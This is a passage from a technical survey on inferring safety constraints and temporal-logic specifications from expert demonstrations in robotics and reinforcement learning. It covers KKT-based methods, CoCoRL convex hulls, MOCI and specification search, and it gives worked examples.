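An integer program, which searches for whole-number solutions to such conditions, can find a map that satisfies them all, but usually many maps do. Chou and colleagues therefore require each cell in turn to be safe and rerun the program. If no map then satisfies the conditions, that cell is unsafe in every consistent map. They also replace short segments of a demonstration with sampled alternatives that do better on the task objective, leaving the rest unchanged. If an alternative moves only one point, that point's new position must be unsafe.

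A test of this method used a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Since each cell can be safe or unsafe, there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduced the number to 256, and adding the shorter paths reduced it to three. Two cells were still in doubt. Every shorter path through one also went through the other, so no task could show which was unsafe.

### Which part of the unsafe region can be learned

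The marked cells are guaranteed to lie within the unsafe region. The real map satisfies every condition in the program, so it is one of the consistent maps, and any cell that is unsafe in all of them is unsafe in reality. This guarantee requires an optimal expert, the correct effort function and a grid whose lines follow the obstacle's edges. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, prove that if some cells straddle an edge, the marked region may extend past the obstacle, but by no more than the radius of a ball that could hold the largest cell.

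The subset can be small. To prove a state unsafe, the learner needs a path with a lower objective value than the demonstration, on which every other state is known to be safe. The unsafe state is therefore one step from a safe one, so it lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's boundary, where $\Delta x$ is the farthest the system can move in one step. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step and an obstacle is four metres wide, no number of demonstrations will prove that the middle three metres are unsafe.

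A robot that avoided this entire outer layer could never reach the interior, but the method may not find all of the layer. If the expert minimises path length, the method can learn nothing from the demonstrations about the middle of a long straight wall, because a path that entered the wall for one step would be no shorter than one running alongside it. How much of the layer the method can learn also depends on how freely the system can move.

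Knowing the shape of the unsafe region can help identify more unsafe points. If the region is a single box with sides parallel to the axes, and two points are known to be unsafe, then everything in the smaller box with those points at opposite corners is also unsafe. Knowing the shape can also prove that unvisited points are safe. Suppose the unsafe region is a single interval on a line, the expert has stood at 2 and at 8, and some point between them is unsafe. Everything below 2 and above 8 must then be safe.

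Chou and colleagues also needed to assume a shape for the unsafe region because the number of grid cells grows too fast with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions per dimension make 100 cells on a floor plan, but ten million for an arm with seven joints. But the guarantee now depends on the assumed shape being right. If the method assumes one box and the obstacle is two boxes with a passage between them that no demonstration used, it may mark the passage as unsafe.

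Demonstrations from imperfect experts are weaker evidence, because a path slightly shorter than the expert's may also be safe. If the expert's effort could be up to 10% above the minimum, a 110-metre demonstration proves only that paths shorter than 100 metres are unsafe. For people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated paths that took over 10% less effort than the demonstration as certainly unsafe. They gave the other lower-effort paths a probability of being unsafe that depended on how much less effort they took. The resulting map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

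### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Sampling paths that score better than the expert's is difficult when a system moves in complicated ways, and it requires the expert's path to be the best one overall. Using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions avoids both problems. These are equations and inequalities that hold at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve.

Suppose the expert chooses $x$ to minimise the effort $f(x)$ while respecting a limit $g(x,\theta) \le 0$, where $\theta$ is unknown and might be the position of a wall. There is then a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for which four conditions hold:

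- $g(x,\theta) \le 0$. The expert respects the limit.
- $\lambda \ge 0$. The limit can only hold the expert back from the unsafe side.
- $\lambda\, g(x,\theta) = 0$. The multiplier is zero unless the expert is exactly at the limit.
- $\nabla f(x) + \lambda \nabla g(x,\theta) = 0$. If the expert could still save effort by moving in some direction, the limit blocks that direction.

The gradient, $\nabla$, gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. Known requirements, such as the equations of motion, add similar terms with their own multipliers. An engineer planning a route knows $\theta$ and solves for $x$, whereas in constraint inference $x$ is the demonstration and the unknowns are $\theta$ and $\lambda$.

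For a one-dimensional example, take a driver who wants to park as close as possible to a shop door 10 metres along the kerb. Her effort is $f(x) = (x-10)^2$, and she stops at $x = 6$. A sign that the learner cannot see forbids parking beyond $\theta$, so $g(x,\theta) = x - \theta$. The gradient condition gives

$$2(6-10) + \lambda = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = 8.$$

The multiplier is not zero, so $\lambda\, g = 0$ can hold only if $6 - \theta = 0$, which puts the sign at 6 metres. The driver still wanted to go further, and only the limit explains why she stopped. If she had stopped at the door, the multiplier would have been zero, and the learner would know only that $\theta$ is at least 10. The answer depends on the assumed effort, as it did with likelihoods.

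Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, apply these conditions to whole trajectories. They consider every $\theta$ that satisfies the conditions for all the demonstrations. A state is guaranteed unsafe if every such $\theta$ makes it unsafe, guaranteed safe if every such $\theta$ makes it safe, and undecided otherwise. The proof is the same as for the grid, since the true $\theta$ is always among these candidates. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the set of candidates to represent the remaining uncertainty about the constraint.

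In one test, people used virtual reality to give five demonstrations of a robot arm serving drinks. The program took 17 seconds to find 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar, the angles at which a drink would spill and how close the arm could come to a customer. Because people do not move optimally, the program looked for the values that came closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. The guarantee does not cover this relaxed version, but Chou and colleagues report that the regions it finds still tend to lie inside the true ones.

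Local optimality is also weaker evidence than global optimality. A path that bends around a large box would still be locally optimal if the obstacle were only a thin line touching the bend, so the KKT conditions may not prove that any area is unsafe. If the path is globally optimal, however, any shorter path through the box must be blocked somewhere. In theory, sampling can therefore always reveal at least as much as the KKT conditions, but only if it finds every path better than the demonstrated one. For systems with complicated motion, Chou and colleagues learned more from the KKT conditions.

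The effort function can be partly unknown too, and the program then treats its weights as further unknowns. How much the program can learn depends on which behaviours the possible weights allow. In one example there were only two weights, but they could be negative, so the expert might have been trying to make her path as long as possible. That could explain her detours without any obstacle, so the program learned nothing. With 20 weights that all had to penalise length, it recovered the obstacle exactly.

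Integer programs get slow as the number of unknowns grows. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, avoid integer programs for limits with straight edges. If the learner knows how many limits there are and which states touch each one, it can recover the limits exactly, just as two points determine a line in a plane. Otherwise, their algorithm alternates between solving for the multipliers and solving for the limit, and adds limits one at a time as long as the fit improves. Each step is an easy least-squares problem, but the result may not be optimal.

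### Choosing the next demonstration

A demonstration that never touches a limit reveals little about where it is. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore have the learner request demonstrations that are likely to touch it. Their algorithm, which they published in December 2025, repeats four steps:

1. At each moment of each demonstration, set the unknown limit's multiplier to zero and test whether the remaining KKT conditions can still hold. If they can't, the expert was at the limit, and the mismatch shows which way the limit faces.
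2. Fit a Gaussian process to these boundary points. This is a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a level of uncertainty at every location, which a planner can also use to bound the probability of a violation.
3. Draw several plausible boundaries from the model, and find the point on each where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should run up against the boundary at that point, and ask for a demonstration.

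The boundary may bulge outwards or curve inwards at the chosen point, so the algorithm tries one start-goal pair suited to each case. It must also estimate whether these starts and goals are safe. In the experiments, some needed only a 30% predicted chance of being safe and others 55%, so a request could be impossible to carry out.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the share of locations that the learned constraint misclassified fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. For a simple wheeled robot, tested with three obstacles of different shapes, it fell from 0.9–5.1% to less than 0.5%. Most of the improvement was near the obstacles' edges. The gain was smaller in an easier two-dimensional system, where the error on one obstacle fell from 3.1% to 2.4%. The comparison measured accuracy after each round of requests, so it shows that chosen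 demonstrations are more informative, but not how many fewer a learner needs. Almost all the demonstrations came from an optimiser, which, unlike a person, can supply a near-perfect path on request.

### Counterfactual KKT

All these methods need equations for how the system moves, which may not exist for a walking robot. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the equations with a neural network model of motion trained only on the expert's recorded steps.

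If the form of the limit is known, the method can apply the KKT conditions directly to the learned model. From one trajectory, it estimated the position of a barrier behind the HalfCheetah robot as −2.98, compared with a true position of −3. For an Ant robot with the same barrier, it estimated −2.05, about a unit too strict. The Ant expert's movements fitted the KKT conditions less well.

If the constraint's form is unknown, a second neural network represents it. The KKT conditions on the expert's steps are not enough to train this network, because they provide little information about the constraint elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore add their imagined higher-return paths, called counterfactuals. They sample 24-step stretches from the demonstrations and make 64 altered versions of each. If a version has a higher return than the expert's actions, training pushes its average constraint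 value above zero, into the unsafe range.

A short lemma makes precise the earlier argument that only an unsafe path can beat a perfect expert's. Let $V^\star(s)$ be the highest return that anyone could still earn from state $s$ without breaking the constraint, or $-\infty$ if there is no safe way to continue. The value of $H$ steps of behaviour is

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H V^\star(s_H).$$

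If an alternative has a higher $J$ than the expert's actions from the same starting state, at least one of its steps must break the constraint. Otherwise, following it for $H$ steps and then continuing in the best safe way would safely outperform an optimal expert. Without the $V^\star$ term, a robot could score well by sprinting for 24 steps and then falling over.

The lemma assumes a globally optimal expert, a perfect motion model and the exact $V^\star$. In practice, the method only has estimates of the motion model and $V^\star$, both learned from states the expert visited. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected rollouts against the true constraints and found that between 92% and 100% contained a violation, depending on the robot. Looking 24 steps ahead was important. For HalfCheetah, none of the selected rollouts broke the position limit on the first step, but 83% were in violation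 by the last.

Training on only one of the two sources of evidence makes the learned constraint too permissive or too strict, depending on the source. In a set of recorded steps of mixed quality from an Ant with a speed limit, the true constraint permits 77% of the steps. A network trained only on the KKT conditions permitted 99%, one trained only on imagined rollouts permitted none, and one trained on both permitted 68%. The combined constraint permitted fewer steps than the true one on all five robot tasks, so it tends to be too cautious.

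Zhang and colleagues mainly compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, the offline method that needs a second, possibly unsafe dataset. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (the area in both divided by the area in either). The mean overlap was 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. To make the scores comparable, they counted the 15% of each map with the highest values as unsafe, so the scores measure how well a method ranks locations, not how well it sets the threshold for calling them unsafe.

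A planner that used the learned maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Its returns were somewhat lower in all four mazes, but with ICSDICE the planner got higher returns than with the true map by cutting through obstacles.

The table shows the average number of steps in violation, out of 1,000, for each of the five robots. The robots ran in a physics simulator called MuJoCo.

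| Task | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedAnt | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| BlockedHopper | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

Returns rose slightly on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper and fell on the other three tasks. On the Ant with a speed limit, the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130, a modest drop given that nearly all the violations were eliminated. The HalfCheetah result is less convincing, because results varied more across ten training runs with different random seeds than between the two methods. On Walker, an imitation method called SMODICE had only 38 violating steps, but its return was much lower.

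The constraint learner used only safe data, but Zhang and colleagues trained the policies in this comparison on the same mix of safe and unsafe data that ICSDICE used, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rejected. The experiments therefore show that a constraint can be learned from safe behaviour alone, but they don't show that a robot can learn the whole task that way.

Zhang and colleagues list two limits besides the dependence on the motion model and a known reward. The weights that balance the parts of the training objective depend on the environment, and the method applies the KKT conditions to one step at a time, although the exact conditions link each step to the next. When they tried the exact version, training failed on two robots and the policies received very little reward on the others.

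The learner must know the reward's gradient as well as its values. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54 to 134 steps. A network can predict a reward accurately and still get its gradient wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on the gradient. Training the network to match the true gradient as well reduced violations to 51 steps, but this requires the reward function that the network was meant to replace.

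## Learning constraints when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown

Methods that infer constraints from the reward an expert gave up need to know her reward function, which is usually unknown for recorded behaviour. But if everyone in a set of recordings drove safely, their trips show what safe driving looks like, even if their goals differed. Lindner and colleagues therefore use the safe behaviour as the specification in their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

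Unlabelled recordings are often easier to obtain than labelled ones, and the demonstrators can be bad at their tasks as long as they are safe. Methods that assume an optimal expert may wrongly infer a constraint from the expert's mistakes. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that this could happen with its own method, which learns limits on total cost when the reward is known.

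### Why mixtures of safe policies are safe

CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of chosen measurements. If $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$ is a list of $m$ measurements taken at each step, the feature expectations of a policy are

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Suppose we measure how many seconds a car spends over the speed limit and how many it spends too close to the car in front. If we ignore discounting, a driver who averages three seconds of speeding per trip and never follows too closely is at the point (3, 0).

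The method assumes that each unknown cost function is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j(s,a) = \phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}(s,a)$. A policy's expected total cost is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $J_j(\pi) = \phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total cost, even if they follow different trajectories.

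Now take two safe policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and choose between them at random before each trip, using $\pi_1$ with probability $p$. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average of the two points, so its cost is a weighted average too. If $d_j$ is the threshold for cost $j$,

$$p\,J_j(\pi_1) + (1-p)\,J_j(\pi_2) \;\le\; p\,d_j + (1-p)\,d_j \;=\; d_j.$$

The same argument works for every constraint at once and for mixtures of any number of policies. A single policy that reaches the same point without any random choice has the same cost, so it is just as safe.

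The points that such averages can reach form the convex hull of the demonstrations. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Each flat face of the hull corresponds to an inequality $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi) \le b$, so CoCoRL uses $\mathbf{a}$ as the weights of a cost function and $b$ as its threshold. This gives a CMDP with explicit constraints, which a standard algorithm can solve for any reward a designer chooses. The method doesn't require the number of true constraints, which may differ from the number of faces.

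Suppose the true limits are $f_1 \le 3$ and $f_2 \le 3$, and three drivers are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). Their hull is a triangle, and its sloping side gives the constraint $f_1 + f_2 \le 3$. The method accepts (1, 1), which is the average of the three drivers. It rejects (2, 2) because the two values add up to 4, even though that policy satisfies both true limits. If a fourth driver is at (3, 3), the hull becomes the square with corners at the four drivers, and its two new faces are exactly the true limits. The method then accepts (2, 2), which is a mixture with weight one third on (0, 0) and two thirds on (3, 3).

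### Why the hull cannot be larger

Rejecting (2, 2) is justified because the first three drivers would have behaved the same way under a law that allowed a total of three seconds of speeding and close following, which (2, 2) would break. The same reasoning applies to any point outside any hull, because the hull's faces are a possible set of constraints that every demonstrator obeys and the outside point breaks. Assuming that the demonstrators were optimal doesn't rule out these constraints, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Without further assumptions, the hull is therefore the largest set that anyone can certify as safe.

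The learner can infer more if the drivers were optimal and not indifferent. Lindner and colleagues assume that each driver maximised some weighted sum of the measurements and that at least two of the demonstrated policies differed in value to her. The driver at (3, 3) could have chosen (0, 3) or (3, 0), so neither speeding nor following closely can have had a negative value for her, and at least one must have had a positive value. She would have preferred (4, 4), so it must be forbidden.

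This is again the argument from reward given up, but it works without knowing the reward. Although (4, 2) is unsafe, the argument doesn't show it, because she may have valued close following more than speeding. Each policy is therefore classed as safe, unsafe or undecided, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using the undecided policies to decide which demonstrations to request next.

### How many demonstrations are enough

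The hull is safe even with only one demonstration, but a small hull may exclude the best safe policy for a new task. The regret is the difference in return between that policy and the best policy in the hull. Lindner and colleagues prove that the probability of nonzero regret tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate, under three assumptions: the demonstrators are optimal, all rewards are weighted sums of the measurements, and the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.

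When rewards and constraints are both weighted sums, the safe set has flat sides and the best policy is at one of its corners. Apart from ties, every optimal demonstrator is at a corner too. Regret can arise only if the best corner for the new task has not yet appeared in the data. If a corner is best for a fraction $q$ of rewards, the chance that the new task needs it and none of $k$ demonstrations shows it is $q(1-q)^k$. Adding these chances over at most $N$ corners shows that the probability of regret is at most $\delta$ when

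$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}.$$

For the square, with four corners and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives 349 demonstrations. It is often far too high because it has to cover the least helpful distribution of rewards. If all four corners are equally common, 11 demonstrations are enough. For a ten-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 corners, the corresponding numbers are about 203,000 and 3,067. With $n$ constraints and $m$ measurements, the number of corners can grow like $n^{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}$, so each additional pair of measurements can multiply that number by $n$. In simulations with a single state, Lindner and colleagues found that more measurements required more demonstrations, while the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

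The third assumption matters if the new task is unusual. If none of the recorded drivers was in a hurry, (3, 3) may never appear, and a car taking someone to hospital will drive more cautiously than it has to. It will still be safe, because the safety proof does not depend on where the new reward comes from.

A further theorem replaces optimal demonstrators with Boltzmann-rational ones, who are more likely to choose better policies but do not always choose the best one. Its proof has a gap because it treats a lower bound on a probability density as the probability that a demonstrator's policy is exactly at a given corner. That probability is zero when policies vary continuously. As demonstrations are added, they still come arbitrarily close to every corner, so the expected regret shrinks to zero, but the stated number of demonstrations does not guarantee zero regret.

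### Estimating feature expectations from recorded trips

So far the learner has had each driver's exact feature expectations. In practice it has to estimate them by averaging over recorded trips, and a driver who was lucky on those trips will look safer than she is. Lindner and colleagues aim for $\varepsilon$-safety, meaning that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any limit by more than $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $k$ demonstrators and $n$ limits, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, they give the number of trips needed from each demonstrator as

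$$\frac{m\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

This formula contains an error. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, but it leaves out the squares in that inequality. A trip's total discounted cost lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the corrected requirement is

$$\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

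In an example with 200 drivers, the published formula gives 775 trips per driver and the corrected one gives 1,937. The example uses four measurements, four limits, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an allowed excess of 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 10. The gap widens for longer tasks, where $\gamma$ is closer to 1.

Few datasets contain that many comparable trips by one person. Lindner and colleagues note that with a single trip per driver, a guarantee needs a further assumption, such as that every recorded trip was itself safe. They also describe a stricter construction, the guaranteed hull, which replaces each driver's point with a region that very probably contains it. A policy is kept only if it would be in the hull no matter where the true points lie within their regions. This removes the allowance of $\varepsilon$, but the guaranteed hull can be empty when the regions are large,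 and finding it takes a lot of computation with more than three measurements.

### Choosing the measurements

Liu and colleagues criticise CoCoRL as too pessimistic. In their view, it restricts the learner to replicating what the demonstrators did, so the learner may perform very poorly on new tasks. They prefer Kim and colleagues' approach, which searches within a class of plausible constraints but requires knowing the reward for each task.

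How far the criticism applies depends on the measurements. In a finite environment, a designer can use one measurement for each combination of state and action. Any cost function is then a weighted sum of the measurements, so the main assumption is not restrictive. But a 10-by-10 grid with five actions has 500 measurements, and the learner can never enter a cell that no demonstrator visited. Coarser measurements give the learner more freedom. For example, if they cover only speeding and close following, a car may use a road that nobody in the data used, as long as it drives there in a familiar way.

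Lindner and colleagues relied on this in their driving simulation. It has nine measurements, including whether the car turned left, turned right or went straight on, but they used only four to learn the constraints: driving too fast, being too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. By choosing these four, they assumed in advance that a car's destination has no bearing on safety. They then applied constraints learned from cars that turned left or right to a car going straight on. With all nine measurements, every demonstration would have scored zero for going straight on, so the hull would have been flat in that direction and the new task would have been impossible. They say the method also works with all nine, but needs more demonstrations and more varied ones.

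Leaving out a measurement that matters is worse, because it makes the car unsafe. If the designer in the earlier example forgot to measure close following, the hull would limit only speeding, so a car that sped for one second and tailgated for twenty would satisfy the learned constraints.

The guarantee is also only as strict as the true limits. The driving simulation used soft limits, under which a policy counted as safe if collisions took up less than 5% of its steps. If the demonstrators never incur any cost, every mixture of their policies has zero cost, so the method can also handle hard constraints.

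### When a demonstrator was unsafe

CoCoRL assumes that every demonstrator was safe, and a single unsafe one can add many unsafe points to the hull. If a reckless driver at (6, 0) joins the four drivers whose hull was the square, the hull gains a triangle with half the square's area, and almost every point in that triangle breaks the speeding limit. Adding more safe drivers can't correct this, because additional points never make a hull smaller.

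The way the algorithm chooses demonstrations may make the problem worse. Building the hull from every demonstration can produce so many faces that the calculations become unstable, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration farthest from the current hull and stops when the rest are close enough. This keeps the guarantee when all the drivers are safe, since a hull built from only some of the demonstrations lies inside the full hull. But a reckless driver tends to be far from everyone else, so the algorithm is likely to add her early. Lindner and colleagues list learning from possibly unsafe demonstrations as an open problem.

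Drivers who obey different limits cause a similar error. An ambulance driver may be allowed to speed, but including her trips in the hull would let everyone speed. Liu and colleagues describe a method that sorts the demonstrations by the type of agent that probably produced them, then learns a separate constraint for each type, but it needs a known reward.

### Estimating the reward and the constraint together

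Other researchers estimate the unknown rewards along with the constraints. Behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Suppose an expert acts to maximise reward minus cost. For any function $h$,

$$(r + h) - (c + h) = r - c,$$

so adding the same amount to the reward and the cost changes nothing she does. A driver's dislike of a road can move from one to the other without leaving a trace in her trips. Something besides the demonstrations has to fix the split, and *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* concludes that a learner needs a way to state which combinations it prefers.

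One approach, according to Liu and colleagues, divides each demonstration into segments and assumes that the reward in each segment is only for reaching a particular state. Another, by Shicheng Liu and Minghui Zhu, solves two nested problems. The outer problem finds the reward that best explains the demonstrations, and the inner one finds the constraint that goes with that reward. Liu and Zhu assume that the reward and constraint are both weighted sums of chosen features. This gives the inner problem exactly one solution, which makes the algorithm converge, but the quality of the result depends on the choice of features.

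Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, split a learned reward into a task reward and a soft constraint that can be carried over to new tasks. They use inverse reinforcement learning to fit the total reward to the demonstrations and, in the same optimisation, attribute as much of it as possible to the task reward, which is built from features that a person has chosen as relevant to the task. The remainder is the constraint. In new scenarios in three simulated environments, their method achieved success rates up to 72% higher than the next best method, and they also tested it on two real robotic tasks. However, the constraint includes whatever the task features cannot express, such as a driver's fondness for the view if nobody lists scenery as a feature.

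Chou and colleagues keep every combination of rewards and constraints that satisfies the optimality conditions instead of choosing one, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this requires full knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

### Experts with different aims

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, deals with a mixed group of experts who share the same hard constraints. Its algorithm, MOCI, receives a shuffled set of trajectories without labels. If a fraction $p_g$ of the experts belong to group $g$, the probability of an allowed trajectory $\xi$ is

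$$P(\xi) = \sum_g p_g\,\frac{e^{R_g(\xi)}}{Z_g(C)},$$

where $R_g$ is the return under that group's reward and $Z_g(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R_g}$ over the trajectories that the constraints $C$ allow. This is Scobee and Sastry's formula with several rewards in place of one. Each trajectory counts towards every group in proportion to the probability that it came from that group. If the groups are the same size and a walk is four times as likely under the first group's reward, it counts as 80% evidence about the first group and 20% about the second. The greedy search for constraints then uses the fit to all the trajectories together.

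Only states that no expert visited can become constraints, so a visit from one group prevents a state from being a constraint for any group. In the test where some experts preferred grass and others preferred rock, MOCI recovered both preferences. It also gave water, the only forbidden terrain, a negative weight in both rewards, so the learned rewards and the constraint both account for the experts' avoidance of water. This duplication does not harm predictions of these experts' behavior, but only the constraint would keep an agent with a different reward out of the water.

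Over 50 runs on a small grid, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average, and 87% of the cells it forbade were truly forbidden. Wrongly forbidden cells became slightly more common on larger grids, where 20 walks covered less of the map. MOCI is conservative like CoCoRL, but less so, since it leaves an unvisited cell open if forbidding it would barely improve the fit. CoCoRL would exclude that cell if each cell had its own measurement. But MOCI doesn't guarantee that the cells it leaves open are safe.

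MOCI also needs the number of groups as an input. If the number is too low, it may merge different tastes into one distorted reward, and if it is too high, it may split one taste in two. MOCI learns only hard constraints, so a single visit to a state is enough to mark it as permitted. It would therefore miss a speed limit that drivers usually respect but sometimes break, whereas CoCoRL can represent one as a limit on the average.

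## Learning formal specifications that can be verified

The constraints discussed so far forbid certain states or cap a total cost, but some safety rules depend on the order of events. For example, a robot that has driven through water must dry off before it can recharge safely. Temporal logic can express such rules by adding terms like "always", "until" and "since" to ordinary logic, and its formulas can serve as formal specifications. A program can test a recorded run against a formula or, given a model of the robot and its surroundings, try to prove that no run will break the rule. People can also read the formula and object to it, which is hard to do with a neural network that outputs costs.

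### A rule that needs memory

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot has to reach a yellow tile, where it can recharge, without touching red tiles, which are lava. Blue tiles are water, and if the robot gets wet, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

A reward that depends only on the robot's current tile cannot express the drying rule, because a wet robot and a dry one would earn the same reward on the yellow tile. A penalty for entering water would discourage something the rule allows, and a bonus for the brown tile would attract robots that are already dry.

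The remedy is to add memory to the state. For this rule, the robot only needs to keep track of whether it is dry, wet, or has already broken the rule:

| Condition | On a blue tile | On a brown tile | On a yellow tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Becomes wet | Stays dry | Stays dry |
| Wet | Stays wet | Becomes dry | Rule broken |
| Rule broken | No change | No change | No change |

A machine like this, with a fixed number of conditions and instructions for moving between them, is a finite automaton. A grid of 100 tiles now has 300 states, and an ordinary reward can penalise those in which the robot has broken the rule. Rewards can handle rules about order if the designer knows what the robot should remember. A learning algorithm doesn't have this information until it has found the rule. Remembering everything is impractical, because a robot with four moves available at each step has over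 a trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

Liu and colleagues also mention the option of training a neural network to score whole trajectories. Such a network can respond to the order of events, but it doesn't produce a rule that people can read.

In temporal logic, the drying rule is

$$H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\,\text{blue}\; S\; \text{brown})\big).$$

$H$ means "at every step so far", $P$ means "at least once so far" and $S$ means "since". If the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been in water, it must have visited a brown tile and stayed out of the water since. A robot that visits blue, brown and yellow in that order satisfies the formula, but one that visits brown, blue and yellow does not.

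Formulas are also easy to combine. An engineer can learn two rules separately and join them with "and", whereas adding two rewards requires deciding how much weight each gets. Even a single learned reward can lead to unsafe behaviour when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward for recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the reward produced safe behaviour on the original grid. When they removed one of the recharging tiles, the path with the highest return went through the lava. A formula that forbids lava rules out that path at any discount factor.

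### Scoring candidate rules

To infer the rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a robot that acts at random. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the $n$ demonstrations satisfies a candidate rule, and that random actions would satisfy it with probability $q$. If $p$ is at least $q$, the candidate's score is

$$n\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right],$$

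and otherwise the method rejects it. Say there are five demonstrations and all of them satisfy two candidates. If random actions satisfy the first candidate half the time, its score is $5\ln 2 \approx 3.5$. If they satisfy the second only one time in ten, its score is $5\ln 10 \approx 11.5$. A rule that is always true scores zero. The best candidate is one that the demonstrators obey but that a robot would rarely obey by accident.

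The score also allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. If one of the five demonstrations broke the second rule, that rule would still score 6.8, higher than the first. Scobee and Sastry's method would have eliminated it after a single violation.

The method needs no known reward because it compares the demonstrators with random behaviour rather than goal-directed behaviour. But a robot acting at random also rarely reaches the charger, so the score cannot be used to distinguish a safety rule from the task itself. In the experiment, the robot started with the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, and only had to find the missing one.

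As with maximum-likelihood constraint inference, a rule that permits only the five recorded trips would score higher than any sensible rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by considering only short formulas about the four colours, which left 930 candidates. The learned rule therefore depends heavily on this preference for simplicity. From five demonstrations, the algorithm found exactly the drying rule in about 95 seconds. It had to calculate $q$ for only 172 candidates, because when one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one always scores at least as well.

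Two later papers make the search more practical. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses a compact encoding of logical functions so that the running time grows polynomially with the length of a run instead of exponentially. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) searches over automata, which are too numerous to list. The search still relies on a small set of predefined basic statements, such as "the robot is on a blue tile". In a real kitchen or street, determining whether such statements are true may be harder than learning the rules that use them.

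### Rules that explain extra effort

A learner can find stricter rules with less data if it also assumes that the demonstrator was trying to save effort. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply their earlier reasoning about optimality to temporal logic. They want to avoid asking anyone to demonstrate failures, such as spilling a drink. But a formula that is always true fits any set of successful demonstrations, so they also require the formula to explain why the demonstrator didn't take an easier route. The algorithm starts with the smallest possible formulas and works as follows:

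1. Propose a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies and no counterexample does.
2. For each demonstration, plan a run that satisfies the formula with as little effort as possible.
3. If a run takes much less effort than the demonstration, the formula must be missing something, because the demonstrator would otherwise have done the same. Save the run as a counterexample and return to step 1.
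4. If no formula of the current size fits, allow a larger one. Stop when step 2 finds no easier run.

As in their earlier work, "much less" depends on how wasteful the demonstrator might be.

Chou and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations if the demonstrations are locally optimal and the set of allowed formulas contains the true one. The proof also requires a planner that finds an easier run whenever one exists, which their planner for systems with complicated motion is not guaranteed to do.

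Even the shortest consistent formula may omit a real rule. In one example, a robot had to go to a mug, then to a coffee machine, and then to a goal. On the first map, the coffee machine was on the way to the goal, so the demonstrator would have visited them in that order anyway. The algorithm learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal. On a second map, the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the whole rule.

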